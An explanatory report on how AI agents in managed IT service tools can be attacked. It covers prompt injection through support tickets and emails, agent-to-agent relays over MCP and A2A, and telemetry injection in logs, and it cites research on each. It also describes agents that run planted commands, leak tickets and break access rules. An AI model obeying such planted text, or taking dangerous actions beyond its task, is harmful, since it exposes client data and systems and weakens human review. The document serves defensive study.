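# Security risks of AI monitoring and automation tools in managed IT services

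## Managed IT services, their AI tools, and prompt injection

A managed service provider (MSP) is a company that runs IT or security for many client organisations under contract. Many of these clients are small businesses without an IT department. Larger clients may hand over only part of the work, such as watching for intrusions at night. The provider's technicians work mostly remotely, using one set of tools for all clients. Within those tools, each client has a separate space for its accounts, devices and data, called a client tenant.

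Vendors now build AI agents into these tools. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading data and calling tools to reach a goal. For an MSP, the data are tickets, emails, logs and alerts, and people outside the company write much of that text. An attacker can therefore try to steer the agent by writing text that it will read. An attacker can also take over the tool itself and use its existing access.

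### The provider's tools and an ordinary incident

Technicians do most of their daily work through remote monitoring and management (RMM) software. A small program on each client machine reports disk space, stopped services and missing updates, and technicians can use it to run scripts on that machine with administrator rights. Requests and faults become tickets in a professional services automation (PSA) system, which usually also handles contracts and billing. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects and searches security logs from many sources. Endpoint protection software watches each machine for malicious programs and can block them or disconnect the machine from the network. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that reads the resulting alerts and decides how to respond.

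For cloud services, the provider's staff work through delegated administrator accounts. The client grants the provider's own accounts administrative rights in the client's tenant, so a technician can reset a password there without a login issued by the client.

Vendors increasingly sell these tools as one product. ConnectWise's *The reactive support era is over* (2026), a July press release from a large supplier of MSP software, lists ticketing, RMM, remote access, a SIEM, backup, documentation, billing and AI agents as parts of a single platform. This is convenient but risky, because whoever controls the platform can reach many clients at once. Criminals have attacked MSP software before for that reason.

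Suppose a server at a dental practice runs out of disk space overnight. The RMM program on the server detects that free space has dropped below a threshold and raises an alert, which opens a ticket. At eight o'clock the receptionist emails the support address because the appointment book won't load, and her email opens another ticket. A dispatcher sees that the two tickets are related, sets a priority and assigns them to a technician. The technician reads both, checks the server's logs, finds that a failed backup job has left large temporary files behind, and picks a clean-up script from the provider's library. The script runs with full rights on the server. The technician checks that the appointment book loads, writes a note and closes the tickets. If the endpoint protection had flagged the script as suspicious, an analyst in the SOC would have had to do alert triage, which means deciding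 whether to close the alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation.

AI products now cover every step of this sequence. They turn emails and calls into tickets, sort and assign them, diagnose the fault, write or choose the script, run it, and triage security alerts. Mizo, which sells AI agents to MSPs, gives the example of an RMM alert about processor load on a domain controller, the server that manages a company's accounts and logins. The agent receives the alert, reads the ticket, queries the documentation and works towards closing the case. Mizo attributes the demand for such tools to technicians' workload, which it estimates at close to 500 machines each in 2026, against about 100 when vendors designed the older tools. Mizo has a commercial interest in this estimate, but an increase is plausible.

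### What current products may read and do

Vendors' documentation is the most detailed public account of how much access these agents have, but it describes intended behaviour, which is weaker evidence than test results.

Robin, an agent from the RMM vendor Atera, talks directly to the client's employees by email, chat, Slack, Teams or a web widget. It reads account data, the employee's device status and the provider's knowledge base. It can then restart services, free disk space, run remote commands, reset passwords and change group memberships in connected cloud services. If it cannot resolve the problem, it calls in a technician. Before Robin can make changes, the employee normally has to enter a phone number and a code sent by SMS, according to Atera's administrator guide, *Robin*. Until then, Robin can only answer questions and read the device. Robin skips this step if a technician assigned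 the device to that employee from the Atera console. The code shows only that someone holds a particular phone, not whether the requested action makes sense.

Providers can also give Robin their own scripts. They choose whether each script runs on users' devices, on one specific device or on the domain controller, and can run it as System, an account with full rights over a Windows machine. Another setting makes a script wait for the user's confirmation. Atera suggests switching this off for harmless scripts, such as one that only tests the network connection. Robin picks a script by its written description, and Atera warns that a vague description can lead it to pick the wrong one.

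Atera's product page says that built-in guardrails prevent prompt injection and that Robin performs only actions the IT team has approved in advance. But Atera's *Configure your IT Autopilot settings*, which uses Robin's earlier name, says that Robin manages its built-in actions itself and that administrators don't have to turn them on individually. This is consistent with the claim about advance approval only if switching Robin on for a client counts as approving all its built-in actions. A provider that wants tighter control can write workflows in plain language, as Atera's *AI Center Playbooks* describes, and can include a request for a manager's approval.

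The same settings let a provider assign Robin to every ticket that arrives by email. Robin acts on a device only for a registered contact with an assigned machine, but it receives the text of the email before this restriction applies. Atera advises providers to exclude their security mailbox and all machine-generated monitoring mail, and says monitoring mail is the exclusion they most often miss.

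Atera's other assistant, AI Copilot, serves technicians. Atera says it can summarise tickets, write scripts, and generate commands and execute them on selected devices. It can also write into third-party systems through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. A technician starts Copilot's work, so a trained person is at least present when a command runs.

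ConnectWise divides the work among several agents. One group drafts tickets from messages, email threads and phone calls; another classifies the tickets, checks their history and assigns a workflow. An RMM agent then inspects the device, diagnoses the fault, applies "the approved fix" and documents the result. ConnectWise promises that the provider's team approves fixes. But in April, ConnectWise (2026) advertised "autonomous execution" for zofiQ, apparently the same product under an earlier name, since nearly the same customer testimonial appears with both. The marketing text does not specify whether a technician approves each fix or approves a type of fix once for all later cases, a difference that matters greatly to an attacker. ConnectWise also offers an Oversight Agent, an AI system that monitors tickets and the other agents' activity.

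Microsoft offers the Security Alert Triage Agent in its Defender products, where it runs automatically whenever a supported alert appears. It is generally available for emails that employees report as phishing, and was still in preview in May 2026 for a set of cloud and identity alerts. Its permissions allow it to manage alerts and read security data. For phishing alerts, it can also read the content of the reported email, which an attacker wrote if the report is correct. If the agent classifies an alert as a false positive, it resolves the alert without human approval. If it classifies the alert as real, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. The listed permissions don't allow it to run scripts or change accounts, so the main risk is that it closes an alert that deserved attention.

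### The agent loop and its single stream of text

Agents of this kind work in a loop. A program gives the model a text containing the developer's instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling them, and the task, and the model continues the text. If the continuation contains a tool call, such as a request for the last hundred lines of the dental server's log, the program runs the tool and appends the result. The model then continues the longer text, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches its step limit. Atera describes Robin similarly, as language models inside a layer of ordinary software that helps to analyse the request, assess the device and choose the next step.

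How dangerous the loop is depends on which tools are in the list and what stands between a tool call and its execution. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents in network and IT operations, arrange such systems on a ladder of autonomy. In slightly simplified notation, they define each rung as

Aₖ = (Rₖ, Wₖ, Gₖ)

where Rₖ is the set of tools that only read, Wₖ the set of tools that change something, and Gₖ the set of gates that an action cannot bypass, such as policy checks, human approval or a trial on a few machines with a rule for undoing the change. An assistant on the lowest rung retrieves and summarises. Agents further up propose a fix, and a controller at the top keeps making changes and verifying the results.

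They searched the literature through the end of August 2026 and found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or execute actions. Robin's password resets and remote commands are actions of the second kind, so providers can already buy a degree of autonomy that researchers have little evidence is safe.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions, tickets and log lines as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, for example, a web form, and the database executes them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with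 parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a query is data, so that the database engine never interprets that part as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark some passages as data and train the model to give them less weight, but David C regards these measures as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make, and he thinks the problem may never be completely fixed.

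Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, exploits this missing boundary. The attacker gets text into the prompt, and the model follows it as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the system, as people do when they "jailbreak" a chatbot. In an indirect injection, the attacker places the text in data that an AI system will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who, without access to the recruiter's system, hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, points out that an indirect injection may succeed even without any input from the user. Agents triggered by a new alert or an incoming email are designed to run without that input.

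On a support desk, the same malicious request can be a direct or an indirect prompt injection. An employee who types it into Robin's chat window is a legitimate user of Robin, so the injection is direct. If a technician's AI assistant later summarises a ticket containing the same request, the injection is indirect. In both cases, the employee has fewer permissions than the agent that processes the request.

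Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks the program's rights can trick it into using them on their behalf. Developers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the agent can only close alerts, the worst outcome is an intrusion that nobody investigates, but if it can run scripts as System on a domain controller, the attacker may gain control of the client's whole network.

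### Attempts outside the laboratory

Most of the public evidence on real prompt injection attempts concerns web pages, because anyone can search them. In April 2026 Google published a study based on Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Google's threat intelligence teams searched the archive for known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were harmless, and many were articles and papers about prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model classified the intent of each suspicious passage and people reviewed the results.

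The remaining injections were mostly unsophisticated. Some site owners had planted pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include certain context, or tried to make assistants recommend their business over its competitors. Some tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that streams endless text. Google found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data and some aimed at destruction, including one that told an assistant to delete all the files on its user's machine. Google considered that one unlikely to work and saw no significant use of the advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

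The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise may amount to few pages if the base was small. The scan also left out most social media and would have missed injections with unusual wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that, in the same week, researchers at the security company Forcepoint published their own evidence of injections on live pages.

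The independent study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection. It found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages came from only 285 hosts, since one operator can add the same line to thousands of pages. Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections, 95% of which used one of 54 templates. The most common template was a command to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers.

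Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections in the crawl on their own sites. An MSP faces a different situation, in which outsiders write into someone else's system. The closest equivalents in the crawl were less common. Third-party content such as job postings accounted for 17.6% of the injections, and comments and other user posts for 1.8%. But the targets that Khodayari and colleagues identified across their material included customer-support agents.

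They also tested whether such lines work by having 13 models summarise pages that contained injections, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These low rates are for crude, reused sentences in a summarising task, and they do not carry over to an attacker who tailors the wording to a particular agent. A crawl of the public web also cannot measure how often anyone tries this on an MSP, because an MSP's agents read ticket queues, mailboxes and device logs that outsiders can often write to but cannot search.

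## Instructions hidden in support tickets and messages

Outsiders can easily get text into an MSP's ticket queue because a help desk exists to receive messages. When the receptionist at the dental practice emailed the support address, the ticketing system opened a ticket without checking what she had written. A stranger's email there often opens one too. Some providers accept tickets only from registered contacts, which keeps out most strangers. But an attacker who has taken over a contact's mailbox passes this check, and an employee may forward a malicious email to the help desk to ask whether it is safe.

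Many organisations also run public web portals for support requests. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger found many of them with a single Google search (*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, 2025).

An AI agent may comply with a support ticket that demands another client's data, even though a technician would refuse. The agent often works with the technician's own access rights, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or exploit a flaw in the service desk's login.

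### How a ticket becomes an action

An agent must connect to the ticketing system before it can read or change anything there. Many products, including Atera's AI Copilot, now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. An application that follows the standard can use any tool that also follows it, so developers no longer have to write a separate connector for each pair. ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない*, which covers a September 2026 talk by MCP's co-creator David Soria Parra, reports that Claude handled over 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP-compatible connections in early 2026.

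MCP has three parts. The host is the AI application, such as a technician's assistant. The server is a program that connects to the external system and offers tools such as "read a ticket" or "add a comment". The client is a component inside the host that sends the model's tool calls to the server.

In a June draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026), the independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin explains that the host relies on the server to limit what its tools can do, while the server relies on an authorised host to have checked the contents of each call. But a language model writes those contents, and text in a ticket can influence the model. The server then receives a correctly formatted call with a valid login, even though the request came from an outsider.

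Suppose the dental practice's provider uses such an assistant. The attacker submits a ticket that describes a printer fault but also includes a passage meant for an AI. Later, a technician asks the assistant to summarise the ticket, or the new ticket automatically starts an agent. The host fetches the ticket through the server and inserts the ticket's text into the prompt.

If the model follows the hidden instructions, it next outputs a tool call, such as a search of other tickets. The client software sends the call under the technician's login, and the ticketing system allows it because the technician has permission to read those tickets. The model then writes the result in a comment on the attacker's ticket, where the attacker can read it. The agent could also change a record, such as the phone number the help desk uses to verify a caller.

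The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. Willison (2025) applied the term to Cato's attack on Atlassian's help desk, described below. A help desk agent does all three in its normal work. Because it must be able to reply to the person who opened the ticket, it can still send data out when its internet access is blocked.

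### The demonstration on Jira Service Management

In June 2025, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger of the network security company Cato Networks demonstrated the whole sequence on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* dates Atlassian's MCP server to May, the month before.

In the demonstration, the attacker was an external user who submitted a ticket containing hidden instructions. A support engineer processed the ticket with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, connected through Atlassian's MCP server. The model followed the instructions, read internal data that the engineer could access, and wrote it into the ticket. The attacker never contacted the MCP server.

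The attack required three conditions, all ordinary on a support desk: the engineer had to use the AI tool on the malicious ticket, the engineer's login had to give access to data beyond that ticket, and the tool had to be able to write where the requester could read. Waizel and colleagues published a description and a video, but no success rate or exact model version. Their work shows that the attack was possible in mid-2025, but not how often it would succeed or whether current models would resist it. Cato sells a product that can block such tool calls.

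Waizel and colleagues say they received no reply from Atlassian, and they regard the problem as a design pattern that other vendors share. In a note to customers, Atlassian lists prompt injection among the risks of MCP clients and warns that letting agents act for people through MCP "carries inherent risks".

The Cato researchers also describe a slower attack, which they do not report testing. An attacker takes over the mailbox of a partner company that can submit requests through the portal. The attacker then submits a request with hidden instructions to add a comment to every open Jira issue, linking to a fake documentation page. The instructions take effect only when a product manager uses an AI template to answer the request. The next day, a tester follows the link from one of their own issues, and the page installs malware on their machine. The tester has little reason to be suspicious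 because the comment appears in the company's own system. An attacker could use any MSP client's portal account in the same way.

Other agents can pick up injections from the same places. According to Snyk Labs (2025), Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published an attack on 1 August 2025 in which an injection reached Cursor, an AI coding agent, through a Jira MCP server. Injections can also arrive by email. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security company Salt Labs hid an instruction in an email to make Manus, a general-purpose agent connected to Gmail, run code. Manus warned its user only after the code had run. Its developer has since fixed the flaw.

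### Second-order injection in Now Assist

In the Jira demonstration, the agent that read the ticket also had the tools to do the damage. One precaution is to let only agents with few tools read tickets, but this can fail if agents can call each other.

Aaron Costello found this problem in Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's service-desk platform (The Hacker News, November 2025). Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, which sells security software for cloud applications, called the technique second-order prompt injection. An agent with few tools reads the malicious text and passes the task to an agent with more tools, which treats it as a routine request from another agent.

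For his test, Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's standard agents where only an administrator could use them. One reads incident tickets and categorises them. The other can read, create and update many kinds of records, including tickets. He also created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. As this user, he opened a ticket containing instructions to copy the contents of someone else's ticket into it.

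When the administrator ran the first agent on the ticket, the agent read these instructions. It could not edit records itself, so the platform's Orchestrator, a component that searches for a suitable agent, found the second one. That agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it as the ticket's owner. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello made an agent give a malicious user the administrator role, and he sent the contents of records out by email.

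The platform's access rules did not prevent the copying, because Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the user who starts the interaction. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes a low-privileged agent getting a higher-privileged one to act for it. In the test Costello documents in detail, however, both agents ran with the administrator's rights, and the important difference between them was their tools. Taking tools away from the agent that reads tickets is therefore not enough if it can still reach another agent that has them.

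Three default settings made the relay possible. Both language models that customers could select supported searching for other agents. Agents deployed to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and the platform marked each published agent as discoverable by its teammates. The attack also required tools that ran without human confirmation, a setting customers can choose for each tool.

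ServiceNow told Costello that it intended this behaviour, and updated its documentation to explain it. Costello also called it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", according to The Hacker News. Customers therefore had to change their own settings instead of waiting for a patch. Costello recommends requiring confirmation before tools change records or send email, and putting agents into separate teams so that an agent that reads tickets cannot find one with dangerous tools.

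AppOmni (2025) announced a product to defend against such attacks on 19 November, so it had a commercial interest in publicising the risk. Still, ServiceNow's confirmation makes this case better supported than the Atlassian one.

MSP products that divide the work among agents, as ConnectWise's does, may have the same weakness. Whether a malicious ticket could influence the RMM agent depends on what the ticket-classifying agents pass to it. If they pass only a category from a fixed list, the attacker's wording doesn't reach the RMM agent. The instruction could still reach it through a free-text summary, or through the original ticket if the RMM agent reads that too.

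There is much less public evidence of attacks on support agents in real use. In his conference slides *Pwning AI Pentesters* (2026), the security researcher Markus Vervier lists as a real case an attack that used prompt injection to make Meta's AI service agents reset users' passwords or change the email addresses on their accounts. The case gets only one line, which leaves open whether the attackers typed the text into the chat or hid it in data that the agents read. It is relevant here because Robin and similar MSP agents also reset passwords.

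### Instructions relayed between systems

Now Assist's agents all belong to one platform. Larger organisations also connect agents from different vendors, often with MCP for tools and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) for passing tasks between agents. The May preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone, so an attacker can enter through one protocol and exploit the trust between agents to reach something available only through another.

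Mohiuddin describes such an attack in four steps. A malicious instruction enters content that an agent reads. The agent calls an MCP tool on an internal service. It then delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which trusts the request as much as it trusts the first agent. The second agent negotiates with an outside service in the first agent's name.

Mohiuddin's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that standardises internet protocols, and it expires in December 2026. It also presents a scanner for flawed MCP servers. He tested it only on servers he had set up to contain the flaws, and left tests on production systems to future work.

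In October 2026, several outlets reported that he had found weaknesses in real organisations. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) names JPMorgan Chase, the security company Rapid7, the database company Weaviate and French government bodies. The Russian technology site iXBT adds Google and the US federal government in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*.

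Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* that two of the flaws have entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. CVE-2026-14540 affected Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases. The server followed web redirects without properly checking where they led, so an attacker could make it send requests to internal addresses, an attack known as server-side request forgery. Google rated the flaw 8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.5.0. CVE-2026-97228, in an MCP server for exporting data from Rapid7, let an attacker insert data into a database-style query. It received a severity score of 2.7, and Rapid7 fixed it in September.

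Both flaws are familiar types of web vulnerability, and developers can fix them without solving prompt injection. They matter here because a malicious ticket could lead an agent to call the faulty server, which may hold credentials and have access to systems that the attacker can't reach. Neither flaw is evidence that an instruction passed through a chain of agents at a bank or a government office, though headlines about agents "infecting" each other might suggest that this happened.

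In iXBT, Vervier, who works at the security-testing company X41 D-Sec, objected to the name "protocol pivoting" because he considers it essentially a kind of prompt injection. He is right about the mechanism, since the attack begins when a model follows text that it should have treated as data. AppOmni had also demonstrated a relay between agents about six months before the preprint appeared. Mohiuddin claims less than the headlines suggest. He acknowledges earlier work on pivoting within MCP in his draft and focuses on attacks that cross from one protocol to another.

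The distinction still helps in deciding where to put checks. A provider may screen everything clients send but not requests from its own agents. The second agent may then follow an instruction repeated by the first, even though it would reject the same instruction from an outsider. Infobae points out that this is hard to detect because each agent appears to be doing its normal job. Antipov concludes that developers should treat messages from other agents as untrusted input and authorise sensitive actions separately.

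Experiments suggest that models do not simply follow other agents' urging. Viljami Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, describes one in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. An agent built on a leading model had to complete a financial report but was not allowed to open the folder containing a file it needed. Before each step, it read a message board where the researchers had scripted updates from ten teammates. Without persuasion, the agent opened the folder in 33% of runs. When teammates argued that it should, the rate fell to between 9% and 17%.

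Teammates' example had the opposite effect. In the main experiment, the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate changed course, and in 98% when eight did. In more than 400 violations, it never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason, which suggests that an agent's own explanation is a poor guide to what influenced it. The researchers tuned the task so that the agent started out undecided, and they did not test hidden instructions, so these percentages do not predict how often a ticket injection would spread.

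Researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL studied text that spreads between AI agents through files that become part of their prompts. A one-paragraph warning reduced the spread to almost nothing, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). The result is encouraging, but it came from a laboratory and does not establish that the same warning would protect a support desk.

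Hand-offs between agents will probably become more common. MCP's developers are introducing a feature called Tasks, which lets an application give a job lasting hours or weeks to an agent behind an MCP server and collect the result later. According to ITmedia, Soria Parra stressed in his September talk that systems must make clear which user an agent is working for. That information alone would not have helped in the Now Assist test, because the agents were working for the administrator. The platform would also have needed to track who wrote the text they acted on.

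## Logs that lead operations agents to a harmful fix

An attacker who cannot open a ticket may still be able to write into a client's logs. Public websites and login pages usually log failed requests, often including text the sender chose. An AI agent that later reads the log to diagnose a problem also reads that text.

Logs are one kind of telemetry, the data that systems record about their own operation. Telemetry also includes metrics, such as processor load over time, and traces, which follow a single request through the services that handle it. An operations agent is an AI agent that uses telemetry to diagnose IT faults and proposes or carries out the fix. Such an agent could have handled the dental practice's full disk in place of the technician.

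Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference, call the attack telemetry injection. ("AIOps" is short for AI for IT operations.)

### How a failed request reaches the agent

Developers often log the input that caused an error because technicians need it to find the fault. If a visitor asks an online shop for a product that doesn't exist, the application typically logs an error with the product number from the request. Web servers also log some of the request's headers, short fields that identify the browser and the page the visitor came from. The sender can replace any of these values with a sentence.

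*Agentic Cloud Decoys*, a July 2026 paper on automated intrusion investigation, accepts that a cloud provider should faithfully record values written by an attacker, but doing so passes the attacker's words to every program that later reads the log. Decoy systems, which defenders set up to attract intruders, increase the exposure because intruders can write freely there and expect a defender to read what they write.

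Attackers have long used log injection, in which special characters forge log entries or cut them short, often to hide the attackers' tracks. Software can prevent this by enforcing a strict format. Telemetry injection leaves the format intact, so the entry still has a timestamp, error code and username in the right places, but the username contains advice about repairing the server.

For the attack to work, the agent must also start an investigation that leads it to the planted text. Pasquini and colleagues found three common triggers for these agents: an alert, a user's ticket, or a schedule. An attacker can set off an alert by sending enough failing requests, and the same requests can plant the text.

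Suppose the dental practice has an online booking page that its MSP monitors. The attacker requests a hundred pages that don't exist, and in each request blames the errors on an outdated component and recommends a particular replacement. The number of errors triggers an alert, which starts the agent. The agent fetches the web server's log, which contains a hundred genuine errors and the attacker's explanation for them. If the agent accepts the explanation, it installs software the attacker chose or tells a technician to do so.

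### The AIOpsDoom experiments

Pasquini and colleagues automated this attack in a tool called AIOpsDoom. They assumed that the attacker has no special access and doesn't know which model the agent uses or whether a person reviews its fixes.

The attacker first scans the target from outside to learn, for example, which web server it runs, then writes a text that blames the coming errors on a false cause and proposes a matching fix. A crawler records the requests that the site makes when someone uses it and picks out those that accept input. A fuzzer, a program that sends deliberately malformed requests, then puts the attacker's text into headers, cookies and form fields, and also requests pages that don't exist. It sends these requests in random order because agents often read only the latest telemetry entries. In one run against a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 entries containing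 the text. Once the agent has applied the fix, the attacker exploits the weakness it created.

The researchers attacked the three applications in AIOpsLab, a benchmark for operations agents. The applications are a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. The researchers used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while Flash also supervises the workflow and takes past failures into account. Both designs ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1.

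The attacker wanted the agent to apply one of three fixes. The first added an outside software source, from which the attacker could install anything. The second replaced a program with an older version that has known security holes. The third weakened a setting, for instance by switching health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections. There were 180 trials, five for each of the 36 combinations.

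The attack succeeded in about 90% of the trials. A trial counted as a success if the agent's final answer matched the fix the attacker wanted, so the figure includes fixes that the agent only recommended. A separate model, o4-mini, judged whether the two matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

The attack's success rate was 84% against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o. The application mattered about as much as the model. On the social network, where many fields reach the logs, the attack succeeded in 97% of runs. The rate was 92% on the shop, which produces far more telemetry that an attacker can't influence, so the agent was less likely to come across the planted text. On the hotel site, the attacker could reach only traces that record the requested web address. Web addresses encode spaces and punctuation, which garbled the planted text, so the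 agent often ignored it, but the attack still succeeded in 82% of runs.

The researchers also ran the agent on a schedule, without any alert that something was wrong. The attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 runs against Flash with GPT-4.1, the hardest combination to attack.

These rates may be higher than they would be in a real outage. The test applications had no faults of their own, so nearly everything unusual in the telemetry came from the attacker. During a real failure, the telemetry would also contain evidence of the true cause, which could lead the agent away from the planted explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are also old models.

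### Why a false diagnosis works where a command fails

Ordinary prompt injections did much worse in the same setting. Pasquini and colleagues took ten standard phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions or a claim to be a developer debugging the system, and attached a harmful fix to each. They planted each injection three times on the social network, with the ReAct agent and GPT-4o. None of the attempts succeeded, although this combination was the easiest for the attacker and the researchers had switched off the model's external safeguards. In just over half of the attempts, the agent identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures. In most of the others, it ignored the text and investigated the errors.

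The researchers think this is because developers now train models to resist such phrases. An order to abandon the task is also easy to notice because it conflicts with what the agent is doing. A false diagnosis fits the task, since the agent has to find a cause and a fix, and the log seems to contain both.

Pasquini and colleagues call their technique adversarial reward-hacking. In reward hacking, an AI system meets its stated goal through a shortcut its designers didn't intend, and here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

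Their other results are consistent with this explanation. The Flash agent with GPT-4.1 succeeded in only 18 of 36 runs on twelve benchmark tasks with real faults and no attacker, and it adopted the attacker's fix in 82% of the attack runs. Although these figures measure different things, an agent that often fails to find the cause of a fault itself is poorly placed to reject a false cause that it reads in the logs.

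A model that kept instructions and data perfectly separate would therefore still be at risk. It would never follow a command in a log, but it could treat a false statement there as true and act on it. Logs can mislead technicians too, but most would be suspicious of a username that contained repair instructions.

The agent can also make the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the planted text blamed missing pages on the web server's lack of support for the current encryption. The agent looked up the server's exact version, which the planted text hadn't mentioned, and included it in its report. Pasquini and colleagues often saw agents add such true details. They expect these details to help a false diagnosis pass human and automated review, but they didn't test this on reviewers.

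The expectation is plausible for an MSP, where a technician may have only a minute to approve a fix. Checking the version number would not reveal the fraud, because the number is correct. The fraud is obvious only in the original log entry, which a summary may leave out.

### Eight models and their commands in LogJack

AIOpsDoom tested two models from one company and counted an attack as successful if the model recommended the harmful fix. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether eight models from seven companies would issue the planted command themselves. Shah, an independent researcher, ran the tests on 9 and 10 April 2026.

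Shah wrote 42 texts and placed them in application logs, error reports, software build output and similar records in Amazon's cloud. Ten were harmless controls, and 32 contained an attack, such as a command to give an account more rights or to download and run a program. Some attacks were presented as a system override. Others looked like a normal repair note with an invented procedure number, or split the command across several lines.

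The agent could read these records and had two tools for running commands. Shah's program intercepted every command and classified it without executing it, so nothing was damaged. Each model read each text five times under each of three prompts:

- The active prompt told the agent that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems.
- The passive prompt added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes.
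- The encouraged prompt told it to execute a fix directly once it had identified one.

Shah used two measures. The hijack rate is the share of trials in which the agent's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one, so it misses cases where the agent slightly changes the attacker's command and then runs it. The influence rate is the share in which the agent issued any dangerous command, including one it wrote itself. The agent might have issued some of these commands without any attack, and the control texts help estimate how many.

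Except for the last column, the results below are for the active prompt.

| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Model detected an injection | Dangerous command on harmless logs | Hijack rate with passive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% | 0.6% |
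| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% | 0% |

Llama issued dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless control logs. Some of these logs described resolved incidents and the steps taken to fix them, so an agent could cause damage by repeating an old repair. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on attack logs, so its influence rate is not evidence that the attacks made it more dangerous overall, although it did run the planted command in 8.8% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the exact planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack trials and none on the controls, so the attack texts probably did influence it.

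The wording of the planted text strongly affected whether the agents followed it. GPT-4o did not follow one openly labelled override in any of five trials, but in all five trials it ran a planted command that cited an invented procedure. Devstral justified running one such command by stating that the logs documented the resolution. Six of the attack texts tried to make the agent download or run the attacker's code. Six of the eight models did so at least once under the active prompt, while the two Claude models never did.

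Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. His totals for the two Claude models don't fully prove this. Sonnet detected an injection in 115 of 160 trials and issued a dangerous command in 31, but these could be different trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clearer case. It identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the outside address where the command would have sent data, but then ran the rest, which changed a setting in a production system.

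One likely reason is that a model can reject a planted command and still act on the false diagnosis behind it. For example, it may write its own command to widen permissions because the log falsely reported a permissions problem on the server.

With the passive prompt, dangerous commands on harmless logs disappeared for every model, and hijack rates fell to nearly zero for every model except Llama. An MSP can add such an instruction at no cost. However, LogJack recorded only commands, and an agent that obeys the instruction may still recommend the attacker's fix in its report, leaving the technician who reads it to decide whether to apply the fix. AIOpsDoom would have counted that recommendation as a successful attack.

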